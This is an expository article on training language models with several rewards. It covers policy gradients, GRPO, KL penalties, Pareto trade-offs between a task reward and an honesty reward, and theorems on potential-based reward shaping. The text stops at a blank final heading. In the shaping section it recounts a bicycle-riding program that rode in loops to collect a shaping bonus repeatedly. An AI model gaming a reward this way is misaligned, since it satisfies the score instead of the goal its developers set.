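# Policy invariance and independent gradients when a model is trained on several rewards

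## Rewards, policies and gradients

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers use this method in the later stages of building large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, and they usually want several things from one model. For example, an answer to a medical question should be correct and should also convey how much trust it deserves. A developer can write a reward for each of these goals and train the model on both.

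It is hard to tell whether the second reward spoils what the model learns from the first, partly because "spoil" can mean several things. Some researchers have proved which changes to a reward leave the best possible behaviour unchanged. Others have derived conditions under which learning from one reward disturbs learning from another, or have trained models on several rewards and measured the outcome. A pair of rewards can look harmless by one of these standards but not by the others.

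Suppose a model answers questions and ends each answer with "I am sure" or "I am not sure". Its *task reward* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its *honesty reward* is 1 when the model is sure and right or unsure and wrong, and 0 otherwise. Stated confidence is one measurable part of honesty, but it is enough to illustrate the concepts.

### Policies and returns

At each step the program is in a *state*, takes an *action*, receives a *reward* and moves to a new state. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; here a neural network computes these probabilities. Lambert (2025) illustrates these terms with a thermostat in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on and turning it off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. One possible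 policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step:

$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_t,\qquad 0\le\gamma\le 1.$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.729 to the return. Policies and environments both involve chance, so the return can vary between episodes. A policy's *expected return*, written J, is the average return over the episodes it produces. A policy is best if no other policy has a higher expected return. Several policies can tie for best, so theorems usually concern the set of best policies.

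A language model fits this scheme in two ways. In the first, each token the model writes (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and the state is the question plus the text so far. In the second, the whole answer is a single action, the question is the only state, and the episode ends after that action. Lambert describes the second as the usual set-up for training on human feedback, with γ set to 1, because the reward applies to the complete response. Models that use tools over many turns need episodes with more than one action.

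Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that treating partial answers as states is unnecessary when only full answers earn rewards. They found that a simple policy-gradient method beat Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then the standard algorithm, by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across their datasets and base models. PPO also differs in other ways, so the gap does not measure only the effect of treating the full answer, rather than each token, as an action. With one undiscounted reward at the end, both choices lead to the same expected gradient, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

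### The policy gradient

Let θ stand for the network's adjustable numbers, its parameters. For a question x and possible answers y, the expected return is the sum over answers of probability times reward. The *policy gradient* is the direction in parameter space that raises this quantity fastest. Only the probabilities depend on θ, and the derivative of a probability equals that probability times the derivative of its logarithm. Hence

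$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y|x)\,r(x,y)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)=\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

The factor ∇ log π is the *score* of the answer, the direction in which changing θ makes this answer more likely. The last form is an average over the model's own answers, so a trainer can estimate it by sampling some answers, grading them and averaging their scores, each weighted by the answer's grade. The trainer does not have to differentiate the reward, so it can come from a person or an answer key. In longer episodes, the probabilities of moving between states also drop out of the gradient, because they do not depend on θ.

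The score has an average of zero under the policy. *KL for a KL* (2026) writes out the argument for a single next token, and it works equally for a whole answer:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y|x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

A trainer can subtract any number b, called a *baseline*, from the reward without changing the expected gradient, as long as b does not depend on the sampled answer. The extra term is b times the average score, which is zero because probabilities always add up to 1, so the model cannot make every answer more likely at once.

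A small example shows how the baseline reduces variance. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability 0.25, and one parameter, the log-odds of a correct answer, controls this. The score is 0.75 for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one, so its average is zero. With rewards of 1 and 0, the gradient is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the gradient at 0.1875, but single samples now contribute either 8.25 or −2.5, so estimating the gradient accurately would take a great many samples. If the mean reward of 0.25 is instead subtracted from the original rewards, the samples contribute 0.5625 and 0.0625. The average is again 0.1875, and the variance is less than half of what it was with the original rewards.

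The usual baseline is the expected return from the current state, V(s). If Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in that state, the difference

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

is the *advantage* of the action: how much better it is than the policy's average. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against mistaking a baseline for a penalty or an additional reward. It alters the noise in the estimate and leaves the expected gradient alone.

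### Group Relative Policy Optimization

PPO estimates V with a second network, typically about as large as the model in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question GRPO samples a group of G complete answers, or *rollouts*, and compares them with one another:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

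When a single reward grades the whole answer, every token in rollout i receives the same advantage. If one of four rollouts is correct, it gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. If all four are wrong, all the rewards equal the mean, so the question contributes no reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) concludes that when a reward function gives most rollouts in a group the same score, the advantages shrink toward zero, and so does the group's share of the gradient.

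The group mean is not quite a valid baseline because it includes the rollout's own reward, but the defect is mild. Using the mean of the other rollouts' rewards instead keeps the estimate exactly unbiased, and Lambert's formulas show that this only multiplies the reward's difference from the group mean by G/(G−1).

Dividing by the standard deviation has larger effects, because it reweights questions against each other. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question. A single correct rollout among 64 gets an advantage of about 7.9, while each correct rollout gets 1 when half the group is correct. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, report that the developers of OLMo 3, an open language model, dropped the division to avoid amplifying questions that are too easy or too hard. For Magistral, Mistral AI instead divided by the standard deviation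 over a batch.

GRPO also limits how far each update moves the model. It multiplies the advantage by the probability of a token under the policy being trained, divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. It then removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch of samples, so the ratio is exactly 1 when the gradient is computed, and the reward part of the update is the ordinary policy gradient with group advantages as weights.

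A separate term restrains drift over the whole run. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of an earlier model, the *reference model*, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio between the two models' probabilities for the answers the new model gives. A larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial when the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, because the text loses coherence without it. PPO-style training subtracts the penalty from the reward itself. GRPO puts it in the loss, so the advantages come from the reward alone; *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. The practice has since weakened. Lambert notes that many reasoning-training recipes switch the penalty off, and Wang and colleagues list OLMo 3 and Magistral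 among those that do.

The penalty changes which policy is best, so a claim that a change of reward is harmless needs to specify the objective. With the penalty, the best policy gives each answer its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with lower rewards therefore keep some probability. Doubling every reward leaves the best policies unchanged when β is zero, but has the same effect as halving β when β is positive.

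### Several rewards at once

With two rewards, each policy has two expected returns, one for the task and one for honesty. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, stress that policies then no longer fall into a single order from worst to best, since one can be better than another on the task and worse on honesty. A policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every reward and strictly better on one. The *Pareto set* contains the policies that no other policy dominates, so any policy that does better than one of them on one reward does worse on another. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reserves *Pareto front* for the returns of these policies, although many authors, including Hayes and colleagues, also use it for the policies themselves.

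Suppose a developer has four policies to choose from:

| Policy | Task return | Honesty return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.74 | 0.72 |

B dominates C, and the three policies other than C form the Pareto set. To train a single model, the developer must normally combine the two returns into one number, which is called *scalarization*. The most common method is a weighted sum with positive weights that add up to 1. In this example, B has the highest weighted sum when the task's weight is below 0.75, and A has the highest when it is above 0.75. Moving the weight from 0.74 to 0.76 therefore lowers the honesty return by 0.30. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) notes that small adjustments of the weights can change behaviour drastically, and that designers commonly set them by trial and error.

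D is in the Pareto set, but no weight selects it. A developer who can randomise between policies doesn't need D, because using A for 40% of questions and B for 60% yields 0.74 on the task and 0.78 on honesty, which dominates D. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a general result of this kind, that weighted sums can reach any point on the Pareto front if policies can be random. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) cautions that it may be too strong in practice to assume that the policy space contains all random policies.

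In the plain policy gradient, both rewards multiply the same score, so the gradient of their weighted sum is the weighted sum of their gradients. This does not hold for GRPO, because it divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which depends on how the two rewards vary together.

### Three meanings of "separable"

People who want to keep two rewards separable may have any of three properties in mind. The first is that adding the second reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. The classic way to guarantee this is potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in a number assigned to each state.

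If g_T and g_H are the gradients of the task return and the honesty return, a small step of size η along g_T changes the honesty return by approximately η g_T · g_H. To first order, the step therefore leaves the honesty return unchanged when the inner product is zero.

The remaining property is that rollouts with different rewards should get different weights in the update, so that one can still tell from the weights which reward each rollout earned.

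Small examples show that none of these implies either of the others. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question, and both rewards allow partial marks. The first answer earns 1 on both. The second earns 0.8 for the task and 0 for honesty, and the third earns 0 for the task and 0.8 for honesty. The first answer is the unique best under either reward and under their sum, so the best policy does not change. But suppose the model starts out giving the second and third answers almost half the time each, with a separate parameter for each answer's unnormalized log-probability. A gradient step on the task reward then moves probability from the third answer to the second, and the honesty return falls. The second and third answers also have the same total reward, 0.8, so GRPO applied to the sum gives them the same advantage.

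Suppose one group of parameters governs the answer and a separate group governs a closing sentence about whether the model had a calculator. The gradient of a reward for a true closing sentence then shares no parameters with the task gradient, so their inner product is always zero. Adding this reward still changes the set of best policies, because under the task reward alone every closing sentence was equally good. If each reward is worth 1, a correct answer with a false closing sentence still earns the same total as a wrong answer with a true one.

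In the final example, the task reward is worth 0.5 and the honesty reward is worth 1. Each combination of pass and fail then has a different total (0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5), so we can tell from the total which rewards a rollout earned. If the model can give only two answers, a correct one with a false claim about the model's certainty and a wrong one with a true claim, adding the honesty reward changes the best policy from giving the correct answer to giving the wrong one. Any step that raises the return from one reward also lowers the return from the other.

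## Proofs on changing one reward without changing the best policy

A program that earns a reward only at a distant goal may try actions for a very long time before it earns anything. Developers therefore often give it extra rewards for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. This can go wrong. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm used a shaping reward to teach a program to ride a bicycle towards a goal. The program instead rode in loops, collecting the extra reward repeatedly.

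Three states are enough to reproduce the problem. The program begins at a start state and can move to a halfway state. From there it can go back to the start or on to the goal, which gives a reward of 4 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the goal has a return of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and going back and forth forever has a return of 0. Suppose the developer adds a bonus of 1 for each arrival at the halfway state. Going straight to the goal then has a return of 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. Going back and forth forever collects the bonus on every second step, for a return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/0.19, or about 5.26, so it becomes the best policy.

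### The 1999 theorem

The bonus does harm here because the program keeps it on leaving the halfway state and can then earn it again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed a bonus that the program has to pay back. The developer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

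$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

"Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that adding a shaping reward F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the task reward never changes the set of best policies, whatever the potential function Φ. Here γ is the discount factor, and s and s′ are the states before and after action a. Multiplying the task reward by a positive constant doesn't change the set of best policies either.

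In the example, suppose the potential is 5 at the halfway state and 0 at the start and the goal. Arriving at the halfway state adds 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 to the reward, and leaving it in either direction subtracts 5. One loop earns 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, so endless looping also earns 0. Finishing earns 4.5 + 0.9 × (4 − 5) = 3.6. Both returns are the same as before the developer added any extra reward.

To prove this in general, add up the discounted bonuses over T steps:

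$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential between the first and last appears twice, with a plus sign when the program arrives in the state and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two cancel and only the first and last potentials remain. If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the last term, γ^TΦ(s_T), shrinks to zero as T grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the program started. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from every policy's return, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

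Starting the same sum from an arbitrary state and action gives Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) for any policy. The advantage is Q − V, so it stays the same, as does the exact policy gradient at every point of training. The shaping reward by itself has the same expected return under all policies, so its gradient is zero. A zero gradient cannot conflict with the gradient of the task reward, but it also gives the program no new objective.

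### In what sense the potential form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that for every added reward that is not a potential difference, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy. A developer who does not know the environment therefore cannot be sure that such a bonus will leave the best policy unchanged. In a particular environment, however, many of these bonuses do no harm. If the goal in the example were worth 5, finishing would earn 5.5 with the halfway bonus and looping would still earn 5.26, so the best policy would stay the same.

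One can build such an environment from a detour. Suppose the program can go from a state s directly to the end of the episode, or go there by way of s′. A potential difference adds the same discounted total on both routes. If a bonus is not a potential difference, then its totals differ by some amount Δ for some pair of routes (or for two actions with the same result). Let the task reward be Δ/2 higher on the route with the smaller bonus. That route is best under the task reward alone, but adding the bonus makes the other route best. For example, the halfway bonus gives 1 for the detour and nothing for a direct route, so it would outweigh a task advantage of 0.5 for going directly.

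The original theorem covers tasks that never end. When an episode stops after T steps, the term γ^TΦ(s_T) remains and can differ between policies. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the standard remedy from a 2017 analysis by Grześ, which is to set the potential to zero in every state where an episode can end. If the program in the example could also quit at the start for a task reward of 0, and the developer gave the quitting state a potential of 6, quitting would yield 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, more than finishing would.

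Giving all end states the same positive potential can also change the best policy when γ is below 1, because the program can collect the potential sooner by stopping sooner. With a potential of 60 at both end states, quitting earns 54 and finishing earns 52.2. Bahrpeyma points out that a potential learned during training won't necessarily be zero at the end, so the developer has to set it to zero there.

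### How a potential can speed learning up

Shaping can help even when it changes neither the best policies nor the exact gradient, because a program in training works from estimates, and shaping affects those. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011), a note that first appeared in 2003, Wiewiora worked out the effect precisely for learners that keep a table of estimates.

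In Q-learning, the table holds an estimate Q(s,a) for each state and action. After each step the program moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. Compare a learner that receives the shaping reward and starts with every estimate at zero with a learner that receives only the task reward and starts with Q(s,a) = Φ(s). Suppose that the second table equals the first plus Φ. Then the errors that the two learners correct are the same:

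$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')\big]-\big[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\big].$$

The tables start out differing by Φ and receive the same corrections, so they always differ by Φ. Within any one state, this difference adds the same number to every action's estimate, so a program that takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random choice, behaves identically with either table. The potential is in effect an initial guess at each state's value, which is then corrected through experience.

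Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the same equivalence holds for neural networks or for programs that respond to the absolute size of an estimate. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict. It also cites a finding by Dann and colleagues that when programs explore by occasional random choices, their learning speed depends on how optimistic the starting estimates are compared with the potential.

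Even a perfect potential can be of little use if the starting estimates are wrong. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates this on a 25-by-25 grid, where the potential of each square was its true value under the best policy. With this potential, the best action in a state has a shaped value of zero and every other action has a negative one. If all the estimates also start at zero, the program cannot distinguish a best action it has already tried from an action it has never tried. If they start slightly below zero, the first best action it tries gets a higher estimate than the rest. Bahrpeyma reports from the same work that adding a constant to the potential measurably helped neural-network learners, although in theory the constant makes no difference.

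There are fewer proofs that shaping helps than proofs that it leaves the best policy unchanged. Bahrpeyma cites one by Laud and DeJong (2003), who counted the decisions between an action and the next informative reward. When that number is small, learning time grows polynomially with the size of a critical region of the environment rather than the size of the whole environment. Gupta and colleagues (2022) proved that certain shaping rewards reduce the number of samples one exploration method needs. Neither result applies to every potential function.

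### Advice about actions, and potentials that change

A developer may want to recommend an action and not just a state. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) extends potentials to state-action pairs, with the shaping reward γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a). The discounted sum of these rewards still telescopes, but it leaves −Φ(s,a), which differs between actions. To recover the best policy, the program has to add the potential back and choose the action with the highest Q′(s,a) + Φ(s,a).

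Forgetting this reverses the advice. At the halfway state of the example, going to the goal is worth 4, and going back before finishing is worth 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24. Suppose the developer recommends the goal by giving it a potential of 5 and going back a potential of 0. The shaped values are then −1 and 3.24, so a program that picks the action with the higher shaped value goes back.

Potentials can also change during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if each move from s to s′ adds γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s) to the reward, where Φₜ is the potential when the agent leaves s and Φₜ₊₁ is the potential when it arrives in s′. The term added on arriving in a state and the term subtracted on leaving it then use the same version of the potential, so they cancel as before. The end-of-episode condition still applies.

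Many training systems store past steps and reuse them later, which can break the pairing. For example, if the stored charge for leaving the halfway state dates from when its potential was 3, and the system recomputes the credit for arriving there with a newer potential of 5, each loop earns 4.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 1.8. Recomputing both terms with the current potential restores the cancellation, but the learner then faces a slightly different problem each time the potential is revised. Bahrpeyma adds that when a potential depends on the learner's own estimates or memory, the proof applies to an enlarged problem whose states include those estimates or that memory, so invariance in the original environment does not follow.

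### An attempt to turn any reward into a potential

Advice is often hard to express as a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published *dynamic potential-based advice*, a method meant to accept any reward. Alongside its usual estimates, the program learns a second value function Φ(s,a), using the negated advice as its reward. It uses Φ as an action-dependent potential while Φ is still changing. Once Φ has settled, γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) equals the advice on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that if Φ started at zero, there would be nothing to add back, so the best policy would not change.

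Behboudian and colleagues found the mistake. The shaped values differ from the true ones by the current potential Φₜ, so the starting potential Φ₀ corrects them only at the first step. The claim could not have been right, because a program that ends up receiving the task reward plus arbitrary advice will optimise the sum. They confirmed the error on a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and advice that rewarded the program for moving away from it. Averaged over 50 runs, the original method never converged to the best policy, even with more exploration. Adding back the current potential fixed this.

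In experiments by Behboudian and colleagues, the corrected method also learned more slowly with good advice than a program without any advice. Positive advice makes Φ increasingly negative during training. The value that the program adds back is therefore lower than the value that shaped its earlier rewards, which makes the recommended actions look worse than they should.

Their alternative, *policy-invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), does not change the reward. The program learns ordinary task values Q and, separately, the value function Φ for the sign-reversed advice. It chooses the action with the highest Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a), where the weight ξ falls in equal steps from 1 to 0. The advice therefore steers early behaviour, but the program eventually acts on the task values alone. PIES found the best policy on the small grid despite bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised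 program on a 20-by-20 grid and when balancing a pole on a cart.

These tests make the method look slightly better than it is. On the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues chose the rate of decay to suit the quality of the advice, fading bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. Someone who didn't know whether the advice was good would have to guess the rate.

### Corrections that use the task's own values

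*Intrinsic motivation* bonuses, which reward a program for reaching unfamiliar states, are rarely potential differences. The older of two remedies, potential-based intrinsic motivation, subtracts all of an episode's bonuses at the last step. The newer one, generalized reward matching, spreads the subtraction over earlier steps. Both make the total bonus independent of what the program does.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, noticed that this is more than the best policies require. It is enough that actions which are best for the task remain tied for best, and that all other actions remain strictly worse. Their method, ADOPS, corrects a bonus F only when it would upset this. Write E for values computed from the task reward and I for values computed from the bonus. The correction that would bring an action's combined value exactly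 to the policy's average is

$$\Omega=V_E-Q_E+V_I-\gamma V_I(s')-F.$$

For an action that is worse than average at the task, ADOPS adds min(0, Ω − ε), where ε is a very small positive number. This lowers the bonus if the bonus would otherwise lift the action to the average or above. For any other action, ADOPS adds max(0, Ω), which raises the bonus if it would otherwise push the action below the average. The proof assumes that the values are exact and that training ends in a *stable* policy, roughly one that can't be improved by changing a single action in a single state. In practice, neural networks estimate the values while they are still learning.

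ADOPS is consistent with the 1999 converse. A developer who must choose a bonus in advance can rely only on potential differences, whereas ADOPS uses estimates of each action's value in the task at hand.

Forbes and colleagues tested three ways of correcting an exploration bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that programs normally need such a bonus to score any. They compared each with a program trained on an uncorrected bonus for unfamiliar states. When all bonuses were subtracted at the end of the episode, the program never scored. The subtraction has to make up for discounting, so it grows exponentially with the length of the episode; after 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, the factor would be about 23,000. Reward matching with a delay of one step did significantly worse than the uncorrected bonus. PIES began well, but lost ground as the bonus faded towards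 zero halfway through training, and never recovered.

All versions of ADOPS beat these older methods, but Forbes and colleagues report a significant advantage over the uncorrected bonus for only one (p = 0.038, 20 runs per method). That version phases the correction in during training and applies it in full only at the end. The evidence is modest and comes from a single game.

Bahrpeyma's review, whose literature search ran to August 2026, compares these results and their assumptions. It finds that the theorems describe decision problems but do not establish how a neural network behaves while it learns from changing rewards, and that they apply only to rewards that developers *add* to a task reward. If a learned model of human preferences replaces the task reward, there is no original objective whose best policy the theorem can preserve, unless someone proves a connection between the two.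 In a newer result, Lidayan and colleagues (2025) relax the goal and let the potential depend on everything the program has experienced. If such a potential is bounded and only rises during training, the program's policy eventually comes arbitrarily close to the best task return.

### Which changes preserve what

The theorems so far show whether a given type of bonus is safe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) starts instead from the object to be preserved, such as the set of best policies. For a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, it describes every change of reward that leaves that object unchanged.

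For the set of best policies, a new reward R₂ is equivalent to the old reward R₁ if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S')+\gamma\Psi(S')\big]\le\Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is best under R₁. Here S′ is the next state, which may be random, and Ψ acts as the new value function. The best actions must achieve it, and all others may fall short by any amount. This leaves enormous freedom, but to use it deliberately a developer would have to know the best actions already.

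Far fewer reward changes preserve the best policy when training includes a penalty or bonus on randomness. Skalse and colleagues considered policies that maximise the return plus a fixed multiple of their entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. An entropy bonus is the same, up to a constant, as a KL penalty towards a reference model that gives all actions equal probability. Under this objective, only potential-based shaping and *S′-redistribution*, alone or together, leave the best policy unchanged. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the average. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both is equivalent to a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other.

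For example, suppose a question has three possible answers with rewards 1, 0.8 and 0, and a developer changes the rewards to 1, 0.1 and 0.5. The first answer is still the best. But with a KL penalty of weight β = 0.5 and a reference model that gives each answer equal probability, the best policy's probabilities change from about 0.55, 0.37 and 0.07 to about 0.65, 0.11 and 0.24, which makes the third answer more likely than the second.

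Skalse and colleagues observe that in practice algorithms often don't reach the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, not just which one is best. They left the exact conditions to later work, where Skalse proved that two rewards order all policies the same way if and only if they differ by potential-based shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) combines this classification with results on inferring rewards from behaviour.

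| Change to the reward | Set of best policies | Best policy with a fixed entropy bonus | Order of all policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Same | Same | Same |
| S′-redistribution | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiplying by a positive constant | Same | Usually changes | Same |
| Any other change that meets the condition with Ψ | Same | Changes | Changes |

S′-redistribution is guaranteed to preserve the best policy only in the environment where it has been checked. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the next-state probabilities change, a reward altered this way can take any average value for the affected actions. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because its telescoping sum does not depend on those probabilities.

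### Potentials for text, and for honesty

When a language model's whole answer counts as one action, the prompt x is the only state before the terminal state, whose potential is zero. The shaping reward for any answer is then γ × 0 − Φ(x) = −Φ(x), an offset that depends only on the prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which shifts by the same amount as each rollout's reward, so the offset cancels and the potential cannot make learning faster.

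When each token is an action, the state includes the unfinished answer, so the potential can change as the answer is written. Suppose a second model estimates the probability that the finished answer will be honest, and the trainer uses this estimate as the potential, with γ = 1. The estimate is 0.5 for the prompt alone. One answer opens by admitting doubt, which raises the estimate to 0.9. It receives 0.4 for the opening and −0.9 at the end, where the potential drops to zero. Another answer opens with a false claim of certainty, which lowers the estimate to 0.1, so it receives −0.4 for the opening and −0.1 at the end. Both answers receive a total of −0.5.

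The individual tokens do receive different rewards, which can help a method that assigns credit token by token. The shaped return from any point in the answer is the remaining task return minus the potential of the text so far, so the potential works as a baseline. It reduces noise to the extent that the estimate of honesty also predicts the task reward. If the two are only weakly related, it may add noise instead.

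If a developer leaves the honesty score in place at the end, with a potential of 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a dishonest one, the totals in the example become 0.5 and −0.5. Keeping the score breaks the end-of-episode condition and leaves an ordinary honesty reward with an offset, which can teach honesty but can also change which answers are best.

The trade-off is unavoidable when the task reward does not depend on honesty. In the earlier example of a closing sentence about a calculator, policies that close with a true sentence tie for best with policies that close with a false one. Any change that preserves the set of best policies must preserve that tie. This applies to all potentials, including those for reward vectors studied in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin, Mason and colleagues, 2017). It also applies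 to ADOPS, which keeps the task's best actions tied, and to PIES, where the advice is gone by the end.

A KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of whatever the reference model already does. If that model writes the true sentence after 30% of its correct answers, the best policy under the penalty does so too, and adding a potential-based reward for honesty leaves the figure at 30%. To raise it, the developer needs a reward under which a false sentence lowers the total reward for the whole answer.

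## Proofs on several rewards: trade-offs, weights and shaping

A developer who trains a model on a task reward and a separate honesty reward usually cannot find one policy that is best on both. Shaping should therefore preserve the Pareto set, the policies that no other policy dominates. Mannion and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves this set unchanged, even if each reward has a different potential.

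### Shaping each reward

Give each reward c its own potential Φ_c and add γΦ_c(s′) − Φ_c(s) to that reward at every step. The telescoping sum from the single-reward theorem applies to each reward separately. For every policy π that begins in state s₀, the shaped return on reward c is therefore

$$V'^{\pi}_c(s_0)=V^{\pi}_c(s_0)-\Phi_c(s_0).$$

The last term does not depend on the policy. If one policy's honesty return is 0.3 higher than another's before shaping, it is still 0.3 higher afterwards. Dominance depends only on comparing policies' returns on each reward separately, so shaping does not change which policies dominate which others.

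As with a single reward, each potential must be zero at the end of an episode. Mannion and colleagues suggest adding a final state with zero potential, which every episode enters after its ordinary last step. They also note that the same proof applies if a developer combines the rewards first and then shapes the total.

Mannion and colleagues tested the theorem on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which a submarine searches a small grid for one of ten treasures. Each move gives a time reward of −1, and the episode ends when the submarine reaches a treasure. Distant treasures are worth more, so each treasure corresponds to a different Pareto-optimal trade-off between time and value. The nearest gives returns of (−1, 1) and the furthest (−19, 124). They trained Q-learning programs on 100 different weighted sums of the two rewards. Some programs had no shaping, some had a helpful potential,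 and some had a misleading one that drew the submarine into a corner without treasure.

All three groups ended up with the same two policies, one going to the nearest treasure and the other to the furthest. The *hypervolume*, the area that the learned policies dominate above a fixed reference point, was 762, compared with 1,155 for all ten policies. In a second version, Mannion and colleagues changed the treasure values so that each policy was best under some weighting, and all three groups found all ten. The helpful potential sped up learning in both versions and the misleading one slowed it down. On the original grid, the helpful potential also led the submarine to some of the eight missing policies early in training, but the programs had dropped them by the end because no weighting of the rewards made them best.

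### Several learners with their own rewards

A related theorem covers several programs that learn in the same environment, each with its own reward. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can raise its own return by changing only its own policy. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) proved that potential-based shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria in games where the players' rewards need not sum to zero. Shaping subtracts the same potential from a player's return whichever policy the player follows, so a change of policy that did not raise the return before shaping does not raise it afterwards. Devlin and Kudenko published a proof of the same result while the article was under review. Lu and colleagues added the converse, that any other form of shaping changes the equilibrium in some game.

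A game can have many equilibria with very different returns, and shaping can affect which one the players reach. Mannion and colleagues simulated a power station in which nine programs each controlled one generator and all received the same weighted sum of fuel cost, emissions and a penalty for breaking operating limits. A potential that favoured high output reduced costs by 2.5% compared with no shaping. One that favoured high output from some generators and low output from others reduced emissions by 5.9%, and one that favoured low output from all of them increased emissions by 40%. They attribute these differences to the programs reaching different equilibria. A developer who trains several models together therefore can't assume that a potential won't change their final behaviour.

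### Changes of scale and constant shifts

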